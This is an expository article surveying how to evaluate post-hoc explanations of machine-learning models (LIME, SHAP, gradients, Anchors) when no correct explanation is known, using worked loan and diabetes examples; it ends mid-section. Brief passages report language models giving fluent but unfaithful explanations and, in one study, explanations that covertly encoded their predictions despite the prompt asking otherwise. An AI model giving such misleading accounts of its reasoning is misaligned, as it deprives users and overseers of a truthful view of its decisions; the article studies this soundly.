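# How to evaluate post-hoc explanations when no correct explanation is known

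## What it means to judge an explanation without a correct one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction, produced after training by a separate procedure called the explainer. People want such explanations because the most accurate models, especially large neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, contrast them with intrinsic explanations, where the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A shallow decision tree, for example, sorts a case by a few yes-or-no questions, and the answers explain the result. Post-hoc explainers build a simplified picture of how the model's inputs relate to its prediction, as Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) describe in *A Meta Survey of Quality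 Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*.

The demand for these explanations is partly legal. A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must notify the applicant of the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons when the lender's model is complex. If the procedure picks the wrong reasons, a lender could give a harmless-sounding reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic. A wrong explanation can therefore do harm, but there is usually no correct explanation to check it against.

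### What explainers return

Suppose a model predicts from a list of symptoms that a patient has the flu. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a method called LIME for explaining such predictions in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, drops symptoms from them at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies nearest the original, and returns the weights as the explanation. In the paper's flu example, sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

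SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also returns one number per feature, but these numbers have to add up:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction for this patient, φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and each φᵢ is the part of the difference between them that SHAP assigns to feature i. SHAP computes each φᵢ by revealing the features one at a time, measuring how far feature i moves the expected prediction, and averaging that change over every possible order.

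Gradient methods return the slope of the model's output with respect to each input feature, which is how fast the prediction would change if that feature rose a little. A common variant, Integrated Gradients, accumulates these slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. All of these outputs are feature attributions, meaning that each gives every input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction.

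*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a rule, a set of conditions such as "sneezing and headache" under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever else the record contains. A counterfactual explanation is the most similar input that the model classifies differently, such as the same patient without the headache.

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates a free-text explanation. In older systems, a second model trained on human-written explanations generates the text instead. Neither method guarantees that the reasons in the text are the ones that produced the answer.

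Anyone can check whether the rule "sneezing and headache" applies to the next patient. A set of LIME weights, however, holds only in the neighbourhood of the original patient, and Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the extent of this neighbourhood is sometimes unspecified. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of attributions does not by itself provide a way to work out a prediction from an input, so someone has to add a rule for using it.

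### Four explainers, one patient

Explainers often contradict each other. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, took a neural network that predicts diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard collection of medical records, and ran four explainers on one patient whom the network had classed as diabetic. The patient was 37 years old, with a glucose reading of 154 and a body-mass index (BMI) of 31.3. The features that stood out, which Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) set out again in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, were these:

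| Explainer | Towards "diabetic" | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | family-history score (most important) | – |
| SHAP | glucose (most important) | BMI |
| LIME | glucose, BMI | insulin |
| Integrated Gradients | glucose, BMI | blood pressure |

The patient's BMI is evidence for diabetes under two explainers and evidence against it under a third, so at least one of the explainers seems to be wrong.

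Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, because they answer different questions. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is w(x − E[x]), its weight times its distance from the average. If such a model predicts higher risk for higher BMI, and a patient's BMI is slightly below the average in the data, SHAP gives BMI a negative number because this patient's BMI lowers the predicted risk relative to an average BMI. An explainer that reports slopes gives BMI a positive number because a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. Rawal and colleagues suspect that explanations also disagree because LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, and a model can behave oddly on records unlike any real patient's. Whatever the source of the disagreement, a doctor looking at the four charts cannot tell from them which one to use.

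### Convincing and correct

If the doctor chose the chart that makes the most medical sense, that would confuse two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A chart that puts glucose first is plausible because doctors know that glucose matters in diabetes, but the network may have relied on something else.

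Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation for it. If the explanation is absurd, the judge will probably discount it. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons the model never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Asking experts to write the "right" explanation in advance fails too, because experts write down what a model ought to attend to, and an explainer also has to account for the predictions a model gets wrong.

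The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is especially wide for written explanations, because language models are very good at producing convincing text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations behind the output. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) offers some evidence that the two properties are related. It used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of several models' explanations on two datasets, and found that the ratings correlated positively with a faithfulness score based on the models' internal workings, more strongly on one dataset than on the other. But the sample was small, as the researchers caution, and a correlation across models would give little help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular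 explanation.

### Two meanings of ground truth

The doctor lacks what is usually called ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. It can refer to which features determine the label in the world, or to which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible.

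A text classifier in the original LIME paper shows how far a model's basis for a prediction can be from what makes a label correct. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are in the atheism class. If LIME is right, the model relies heavily on stray words from the message header, although a post is about atheism because of what its author discusses. An explanation that pointed to religious vocabulary would then have been closer to the real difference between the subjects but a less accurate account of the model.

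Faithfulness concerns the model, so the ground truth for judging an explainer is the correct account of the model's prediction, known independently of that explainer. This account is normally unavailable for a model that needs post-hoc explanation, because the reasons for its predictions cannot simply be read off the network. Annotation does not supply it either. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes tests in which researchers add an irrelevant object to an image and expect a good explainer to give the object's pixels no weight. This expectation is fair only if the network ignores the object. A badly trained network might use it, and the test would then penalise an explainer that correctly reported this.

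It looks more promising to experiment by removing a feature and seeing how the prediction changes. But most models cannot run on a record with a missing value, and a patient always has some blood pressure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the experimenter therefore has to substitute an estimated or altered value, which may produce an input unlike any the model receives in use. The substitute then causes part of the change in the prediction.

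### A loan model with a known answer

The problem is easier to see in a model small enough to read. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and approves a loan exactly when the applicant's income is high. The lender also has postcodes for its 1,000 applicants, each either north or south. High-income applicants mostly live in the north and low-income applicants mostly live in the south, so postcode matches income for 900 of the 1,000.

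| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (approved) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Low income (refused) | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Explanation A names income as the reason for a decision, and explanation B names postcode. The rule is visible, so we know the ground truth about the model and can tell that A is correct and B is not. A would still be correct if income had no bearing on who repays, because that is a fact about the world, not about the model. A refused applicant who relied on B and moved to a new postcode would be refused again. Chen and colleagues observe that an explanation meant to tell loan applicants what to change should have no false positives, meaning that acting on the named feature should change the outcome.

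Plausibility cannot separate the two explanations, since many people would readily believe that a lender judges applicants by where they live. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution that satisfies three properties they consider desirable. Working out the SHAP attribution for an approved applicant from the north tests whether this result can separate the two explanations.

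If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the model's average output is 0.5, and SHAP divides the other 0.5 of an approval between income and postcode. Lundberg and Lee define the expected prediction for a partly revealed record as the model's average output over the cases that share the revealed features. If the postcode is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because 450 of the 500 northerners have high incomes, and income then adds the last 0.1. If income is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and postcode adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives income 0.3 and postcode 0.2. Lundberg and Lee also offer a simpler calculation that treats the features as independent. Postcode then carries no information about income, so income gets the whole 0.5 and postcode gets zero.

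So the same theorem, applied to the same applicant, gives postcode either two fifths of the credit or none. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the theorem gives a unique answer only once someone has chosen how to value a partial set of features. The figure of 0.2 is a reasonable account of what an onlooker can infer about the likely decision from a northern postcode, but it is wrong as an account of what the model computes.

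### What the evaluator can get at

Without the rule in view, an evaluator's chances of telling A from B depend on access, and here there are three levels.

The lowest level of access is a file of past inputs with the model's predictions and their explanations. Rawal and colleagues designed their metric, AXE, to run on such records alone. An outsider with the lender's file would find that A and B fit 900 of the applicants equally well and differ only on the 100 whose income and postcode do not match. A smaller file might contain very few such applicants.

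An evaluator who can query the model freely can also submit any input and read the output. They can easily take a refused southerner's record, change the postcode to a northern one and check whether the model still refuses. LIME itself needs this kind of access. Its inventors say that it treats the model as a black box, but in one of their timings it ran the model 5,000 times to explain a prediction. Explaining a single prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

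Full access also covers the model's weights and internal states. Gradient methods usually need it, as do some metrics. For example, Zhang and colleagues mask the pixels that an explanation ranks lowest and measure how much the activity in one of the network's middle layers changes. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and observe the effect.

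Black-box evaluation means scoring explanations without access to the model's weights or internal states, whether the evaluator can query the model or has only records. Regulators, customers and outside researchers are often in one of these positions. The developers of a large network are better off because they can inspect every weight, but even full access does not give them the correct explanation, so they still need an explainer.

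### From a score to a claim

Any evaluator can compute an explanation's observable properties, which are those that can be worked out from inputs, predictions and explanations alone. One example is how often applicants with the same explanation receive the same decision. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. But faithfulness is a claim about the model, so inferring it from a metric requires a justification.

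*Position* (2026) argues that even the value of stability and sparsity, which many metrics reward by default, is a hypothesis to test for each task. Evaluators also cannot rely on the metrics to agree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for any two of three well-known metrics, there are cases in which the two metrics rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

They argue that an explanation does not by itself determine what it claims. One reader may understand B, the single word "postcode", to mean that the decision depends on postcode, so that a different postcode would have changed the decision. That is false for every applicant. Another may understand it to mean that postcode is a good guide to the decision, which is true for this lender's applicants. A metric that rewards good guides may measure something real, and measure it well, but its users still need an argument before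 they treat a high score as evidence of what the model depends on.

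## The view that explanations must agree with the model's own predictions

The most direct way to justify a score is to argue that it measures part of what faithfulness means. Suppose a model labels one landscape photograph "savannah" and another "rainforest", and the explanation for each label is that the picture contains a zebra. The presence of a zebra cannot settle both labels, so we can tell that at least one explanation is false or leaves out something that mattered, even if we don't know the correct explanation for either label.

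According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an explanation that can be used to make decisions is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. They trace this principle to an assumption behind much existing practice, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that reason in the same way do make the same predictions, so an explanation that disagrees with the model's decisions is faulty whatever the true explanation is. However, agreement doesn't show that an explanation captures the model's reasoning, because different reasoning can produce the same predictions. For example, if every applicant's postcode matched their income, a lender that looked only at postcodes would make the same decisions as one that looked only at income.

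### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the principle into two measures. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x and e(x) for the explanation of that prediction, and draw another input x′ at random from the cases the model meets in use. Then:

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

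Averaging over all x gives a score for the explainer as a whole.

Consistency and sufficiency differ in which other inputs they compare. For example, a picture may contain both a zebra and a baobab tree but have the explanation "contains a baobab tree". Consistency doesn't compare it with pictures explained by "contains a zebra", because its explanation is different. Sufficiency does, because the picture contains a zebra, and if that was reason enough to predict "savannah" elsewhere, it should be reason enough here. Measuring sufficiency therefore needs a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a new input, and Dasgupta and colleagues require that this depend only on the input, not on its label.

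In one example, a model predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Anchors gave the same rule as its explanation for 2,364 of the test records, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the rule's consistency is 1.0. But the rule's conditions held for 7,438 records, and the model predicted a low income for only 7,049 of those, so its sufficiency is 0.95.

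*A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) gives an earlier definition that is stricter about what must match. It requires inputs with nearly the same explanation to have nearly the same representation inside the network, which only someone with full access can check.

### Guessing the prediction from the explanation

Consistency is also the score in a guessing game. A player sees an explanation but not the input, and has to name the model's prediction. One player guesses at random, in proportion to how often each prediction goes with that explanation. If 90% of the pictures explained by "contains a zebra" have the label "savannah", this player guesses "savannah" 90% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the random player's accuracy is exactly the consistency score. The best player always names the most common prediction, and the two error rates are never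 far apart:

best player's error ≤ random player's error ≤ 2 × best player's error

The first inequality holds because nobody can beat the best player. For the second, let p be the share of the most common prediction among cases with a given explanation. The random player can be wrong only if the guess or the model's prediction differs from the most common one. Each event has probability 1 − p, which is the best player's error.

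To apply this to the lender's two explanations, each has to include the value of the feature it names, since the bare word "income" would be the same for everyone. Explanation A is then "high income" or "low income". All applicants with the same one get the same decision, so A's consistency is 1.0. Explanation B is "lives in the north" or "lives in the south". The model approves 90% of northerners, so consistency is 0.9 at an approved northerner and 0.1 at a refused one, and the south is the mirror image. Postcode matches income for 90% of applicants, so the average is

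0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The random player's error is 0.18. The best player's error is 0.10, which comes from the 100 applicants whose postcode and income do not match. Sufficiency gives the same figures here, because each explanation is given to everyone it applies to.

A's lead depends entirely on those 100 applicants. Without them, B would also score 1.0, although the model would still ignore postcodes. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that the scores depend on the population. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. When they divided the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four explainers on one (0.93) and SHAP on the other (0.89). This dependence is sensible if an explanation is meant as a guide to decisions about a particular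 population. But a perfect score may reflect a coincidence in the data rather than what the model computes.

### What the definitions imply for common explainers

For some explainers, the consistency and sufficiency scores follow from how the explainer works. For example, an explainer can fit a decision tree to a complicated model's predictions and give each case's path through the tree as the explanation. Every case follows one path, so an explanation applies to exactly the cases that receive it. Consistency and sufficiency therefore both equal the chance that two random cases on the same path get the same prediction from the original model.

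An Anchors rule can also hold for cases that received a different rule. Its sufficiency, called precision in the Anchors method, is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction. The search is already designed to keep this share high. The rule's consistency may be higher or lower than its sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues also convert counterfactuals into rules. If the nearest patient with a different diagnosis is at distance d, every patient closer than d should share the original diagnosis.

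SHAP has perfect consistency because its numbers always add up to the prediction minus a constant. Two cases with identical numbers therefore have identical predictions, and a player of the guessing game can get the prediction by adding the numbers and the constant. This proof doesn't depend on how SHAP divides the total, so the two versions of SHAP that gave different amounts of credit to an approved northerner's postcode are both perfectly consistent. An explainer that assigns 0.5 to postcode for every approved applicant and −0.5 for every refused one is also perfectly consistent.

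LIME can give the same explanation for points that a model puts in different classes. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a model with two features that outputs 1 when they have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The model puts (2.5, 0.5) in class 1 and (−2.5, 0.5) in class 0, but for both points LIME gives the second feature a weight of 0.44 and the first no weight. This happens because LIME's weights measure support for whichever class the model chose, and near each point a higher value of the second feature supports that class. Adding the class name to the explanation would make LIME perfectly consistent without changing either weight.

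Gradients fail this test because two models whose outputs differ by a constant have the same gradients everywhere. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore regard the explanation as incomplete until it also supplies the constant. It is not clear that this is a fault. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that gradients were never meant to divide up the whole prediction. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. They consider these weights as important an explanation as the products of weights and feature values, which add up to the prediction.

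Shanklin and colleagues stress that an explanation's meaning depends on how it is read. The argument from meaning therefore applies only if the explanation is read as giving grounds for the whole prediction. A list of slopes, for example, contains no prediction that could disagree with the model's.

### Four ways to explain a film review

Dasgupta and colleagues also tried the measures on explainers whose relative quality they could judge in advance. They trained a linear model on 80% of 10,433 film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The model adds up a weight for each word, so anyone can see which words matter. They then ran four explainers on the remaining reviews. Each score in the table is an average over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

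| Explainer | What it highlights | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | the word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | the words in its rule | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First Word | the first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All Words | the whole review | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three explainers ranked in the expected order, since Top Coefficient uses the model's own weights, Anchors can only query the model, and First Word ignores it. All Words scored zero because the estimation method gives no credit for explanations that never recur. By definition, both of its scores should be 1.0. An explainer that returns the entire review therefore satisfies both requirements perfectly without telling the reader which words mattered.

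Top Coefficient names a word that carries the most weight, but it scores well below 1.0, partly because the other words in a review can outweigh it. Explanation B in the loan example falls short because it names a feature the model never uses. The score alone doesn't distinguish a true but partial reason from a false one. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explainer to fall short somewhere, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

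### Axioms for attributions

Other researchers place requirements on the explainer itself, in the form of axioms. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients this way. They had found that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or the side effects of altering the data. Their axioms compare the input with a baseline, a neutral reference input such as a black image:

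- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature on which the model does not depend at all gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
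- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Each of these seems like a property any correct attribution must have. Sundararajan and colleagues use sensitivity to reject plain gradients. Their example is a function of one feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature zero attribution, even though moving it from its baseline of 0 raised the output to 1.

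Axioms can also single out a method. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that accumulate slopes along a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients satisfies symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates a similar uniqueness theorem for SHAP, based on Lundberg and Lee's three properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction, and an absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee call this last property "consistency", but it involves two models, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues use the term for a property involving two inputs to one model.

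The two uniqueness theorems pick out different attributions. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first feature is always the smaller one along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley calculation switches the features to their input values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second of the two is switched, so each feature gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that proofs singling out Integrated Gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

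### Why the axioms do not secure correct inferences

People usually want an attribution so that they can infer how a model behaves. For example, a user might apply a rule to the attributions to infer whether a slightly higher income would raise a particular applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked whether the axioms make such inferences reliable. They considered all complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They proved that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet, these methods may do no better than random guessing at such inferences.

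A model with income as its only feature shows why. Suppose its average score over the reference cases is 0.5 and it gives this applicant 0.8. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be +0.3. One model that fits this description could have a score that rises with income at the applicant's level, while another's peaks just below that level and is falling there. Any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. The problem extends to SHAP and Integrated Gradients on models with many features, because both methods are linear and so handle each part of a sum of one-feature models separately.

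Completeness causes this problem because it ties the attribution to the model's output on reference cases that may be far from the applicant. Gradients violate completeness, but they would distinguish the two models because one slope is positive and the other negative. An axiom that seems to be part of the meaning of "contribution" can therefore make an attribution less useful for a question about local behaviour.

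The result limits what a method can guarantee across a class of models, but it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads about every model. Adding up an applicant's SHAP values still gives the difference between their score and the average. For other uses, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Answering the applicant's question takes only one more run, with a higher income.

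*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a simple linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. Its own theorems show that attribution to individual features fails even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that attribution to groups of features can succeed in these cases.

### Robustness and simplicity

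Many metrics reward explanations for being stable or short. Chen and colleagues describe two common measures of robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a distance r of the original:

max-sensitivity at x = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Local stability divides each change in the explanation by the distance between the two inputs and then takes the maximum, so it also penalises explanations that change abruptly between very close inputs.

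The practical argument for robustness is that users lose trust in an explainer, or draw the wrong lesson from it, if two nearly identical patients get very different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg also find a theoretical argument in the literature. It assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs are a sign of unfaithfulness.

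Faithful explanations need not be robust, however, because a model can make the same prediction from different evidence. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) discusses models that use one feature to decide which others to use. In its example, a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain might check troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, and then rely on cardiac imaging if troponin is abnormal and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. Two patients just either side of the threshold could get the same prediction, but a faithful explanation would have to change between them. Robustness is not enough for faithfulness either, since an explainer that names postcode for every applicant has a max-sensitivity of zero even if the model ignores postcode.

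Simplicity, which Chen and colleagues call complexity or compactness, concerns how much effort an explanation takes to understand. A basic measure is the number of features or conditions the explanation contains. Simplicity matters because a loan applicant, for example, may not have time to study a long explanation. But Chen and colleagues observe that simplicity trades off against faithfulness, since a short explanation of a complicated model has to omit something.

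*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that simplicity and faithfulness can conflict completely, because on some tasks minimal explanations have zero faithfulness. The paper studies neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. A minimal explanation is a minimal part of the graph that determines the class, and it counts as faithful only if disturbing it changes the prediction and disturbing the rest of the graph does not. The conflict might arise when a model looks for a particular ring of atoms and a molecule has two of them. The shortest explanation names one ring, but removing that ring doesn't change the prediction because the other remains. Simplicity metrics can even score deliberately damaged explanations higher than intact ones.

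### Approved because approved

Suppose the lender's explanation for every approval is "approved because approved", and for every refusal "refused because refused". All applicants with the same explanation get the same decision, so consistency is 1.0. The explanations are also very short, and perfectly robust as long as the decision stays the same, but they don't show why the model approved or refused anyone.

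A defender of the two measures can reply that sufficiency requires being able to tell from the input alone whether an explanation applies. "Approved" fails this requirement because nobody can tell from an application form whether it applies without running the model. The requirement rules out explanations that state the decision outright, but an explainer can still reveal the decision through its choice of which feature to name.

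An explainer C could give "high income" as the reason for every approval and the applicant's postcode as the reason for every refusal. C's consistency would be 1.0, because everyone who gets a postcode explanation has been refused, even though C gives all 500 refused applicants a reason the model never used. Sufficiency detects part of the problem, because "lives in the south" also applies to 50 approved applicants and "lives in the north" to 450. Sufficiency is 1.0 for the 500 approved applicants, 0.9 for the 450 refused southerners and 0.1 for the 50 refused northerners. The average is 0.91, which is still higher than B's 0.82.

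Some explainers do encode the label in their choice of features. Jethani and colleagues studied a method called L2X, which trains one network to select the important features of an input and a second network to predict the label from the selection. When they let it select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the second network still identified the digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness doesn't carry enough information for that. The first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, and the second had learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues prove that methods of this kind that penalise longer selections will select at most one feature at their optimum, provided each input has a definite label and there are at least as many features as classes.

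Their remedy, EVAL-X, resembles sufficiency. It trains a separate network on randomly chosen features, so that the choice of features carries no information about the label, and measures how well that network can predict the label from the features the explainer selected. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, worked out the exact conditions under which a selection of features leaks no extra information, found that existing methods did not meet them, and built a method that does.

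Detecting such codes in finished explanations is harder. Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, prove that EVAL-X and two other published scores do not reliably rank explanations without a hidden code above explanations with one. They developed a score that reliably does so and applied it to a language model's explanations in a sentiment-analysis task. They found that the explanations encoded the predictions, although the prompt had asked for explanations that did not.

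## The view that explanations are tested by changing the input

Consistency and sufficiency could distinguish income from postcode only because some applicants' postcodes did not match their incomes. An evaluator who can query the model does not need such applicants and can instead change the postcode on any record and check the new decision.

On this view, saying that income mattered to a decision means that a different income could have led to a different decision. An experiment can test that claim, and the result is a fact about the model even if no one knows the correct explanation. *RISE* (2018) introduced two popular metrics of this kind for image models and describes them as causal. It argues that human judges cannot tell whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision, but that altering the image and observing the output can reveal this. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon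 Set* (2026) uses the rule that if an explanation ranks one feature above another, changing the first should affect the output more than an equal change to the second.

People who receive explanations may test them by changing the input themselves. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes a hypothetical woman whose loan application scores 70 when the minimum is 75. The explanation gives a small weight to the $1,000 income of her co-applicant, a friend. She applies again with her mother, who earns $1,200, and expects a slightly higher score. The score is still 70, so she concludes that the explanation was untruthful.

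### Switching income and postcode

The lender's model uses only income, so switching an applicant's income between high and low always reverses the decision, and switching the postcode never does. Suppose an explanation's score is the share of applicants whose decision changes when the evaluator switches the feature it names. Explanation A (income) then scores 1, and explanation B (postcode) scores 0.

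Unlike consistency, this test would still distinguish A from B if every applicant's postcode matched their income, although the evaluator would then have to submit records unlike any real applicant's. The test also penalises explainer C, which named income for approvals but postcode for refusals. C's sufficiency was 0.91, but it scores only 0.5 here because switching postcodes does not change the decision for the 500 refused applicants.

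Switching a feature is easy when it has only two values, but a pixel or a word has no obvious opposite. The designer of a metric therefore has to decide what replaces a removed feature, how many features to change at once, and how far to change them. The choice of replacement affects the score even for a feature with two values. If the evaluator replaced each income with that of a randomly drawn applicant, half the draws would leave the income unchanged, and A would score 0.5.

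### Removing and restoring features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language-processing models, proposed two measures for explanations that pick out words in a text. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the full text x, and r for the words the explanation names. The evaluator runs the model again on the text without those words, written x∖r, and on those words alone:

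comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

ERASER sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that is 70% confident that a short film review is positive. When the words in the explanation are removed, its confidence falls to 40%, so comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is 0.3. High comprehensiveness is good because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. ERASER's sufficiency score measures the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be low because they should preserve most of the model's confidence.

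Papers differ in the sign they give ERASER sufficiency. Hsia and colleagues reverse the subtraction so that higher is better. In their tables, a score of −0.1 therefore means that the model lost confidence, whereas in those of DeYoung and colleagues it means that the model gained confidence. Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different measure, which uses other inputs to which the explanation applies, not a cut-down copy of the same input.

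Both measures need a list of words, but an attribution gives every word a number, so someone has to choose how many words to include. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of words that human annotators had marked in each dataset. They also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Because the scores depend on the model as well as the explanation, they also reported scores for a random ordering of the words for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, against 0.06 for the random ordering, and an ERASER sufficiency of 0.09, against 0.33.

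The metrics from *RISE*, deletion and insertion, avoid choosing a number by going through the whole ranking. For deletion, the evaluator replaces the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, a batch at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average confidence along the way:

deletion ≈ average over k of f(x with the top k batches replaced)

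With a good explanation, confidence drops sharply early on, so a low area under the confidence curve is better. Insertion starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the real pixels in the same order, so a high area is better.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define deletion differently. They remove the least important pixels first and measure how far the output has moved. They show that the deletion and insertion areas always add up to 1 if the evaluator uses the same replacement for both, so the second score would add no information. They follow the standard practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

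### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Instead of removing features, an evaluator can disturb them. *OpenXAI* (2022), another benchmark, includes the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise added to the top k features

PGU is the same average with the noise added to all the other features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) explains that the noise usually comes from a bell curve whose width the evaluator chooses. *OpenXAI* combines the results for every value of k. Because PGI ignores the direction of the change, it also rises when disturbing a feature makes the model more confident, whereas comprehensiveness falls.

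Prediction gaps use only the order of the features. Infidelity also tests the numbers in an attribution, by treating them as a forecast. Shanklin and colleagues write it as follows, where φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

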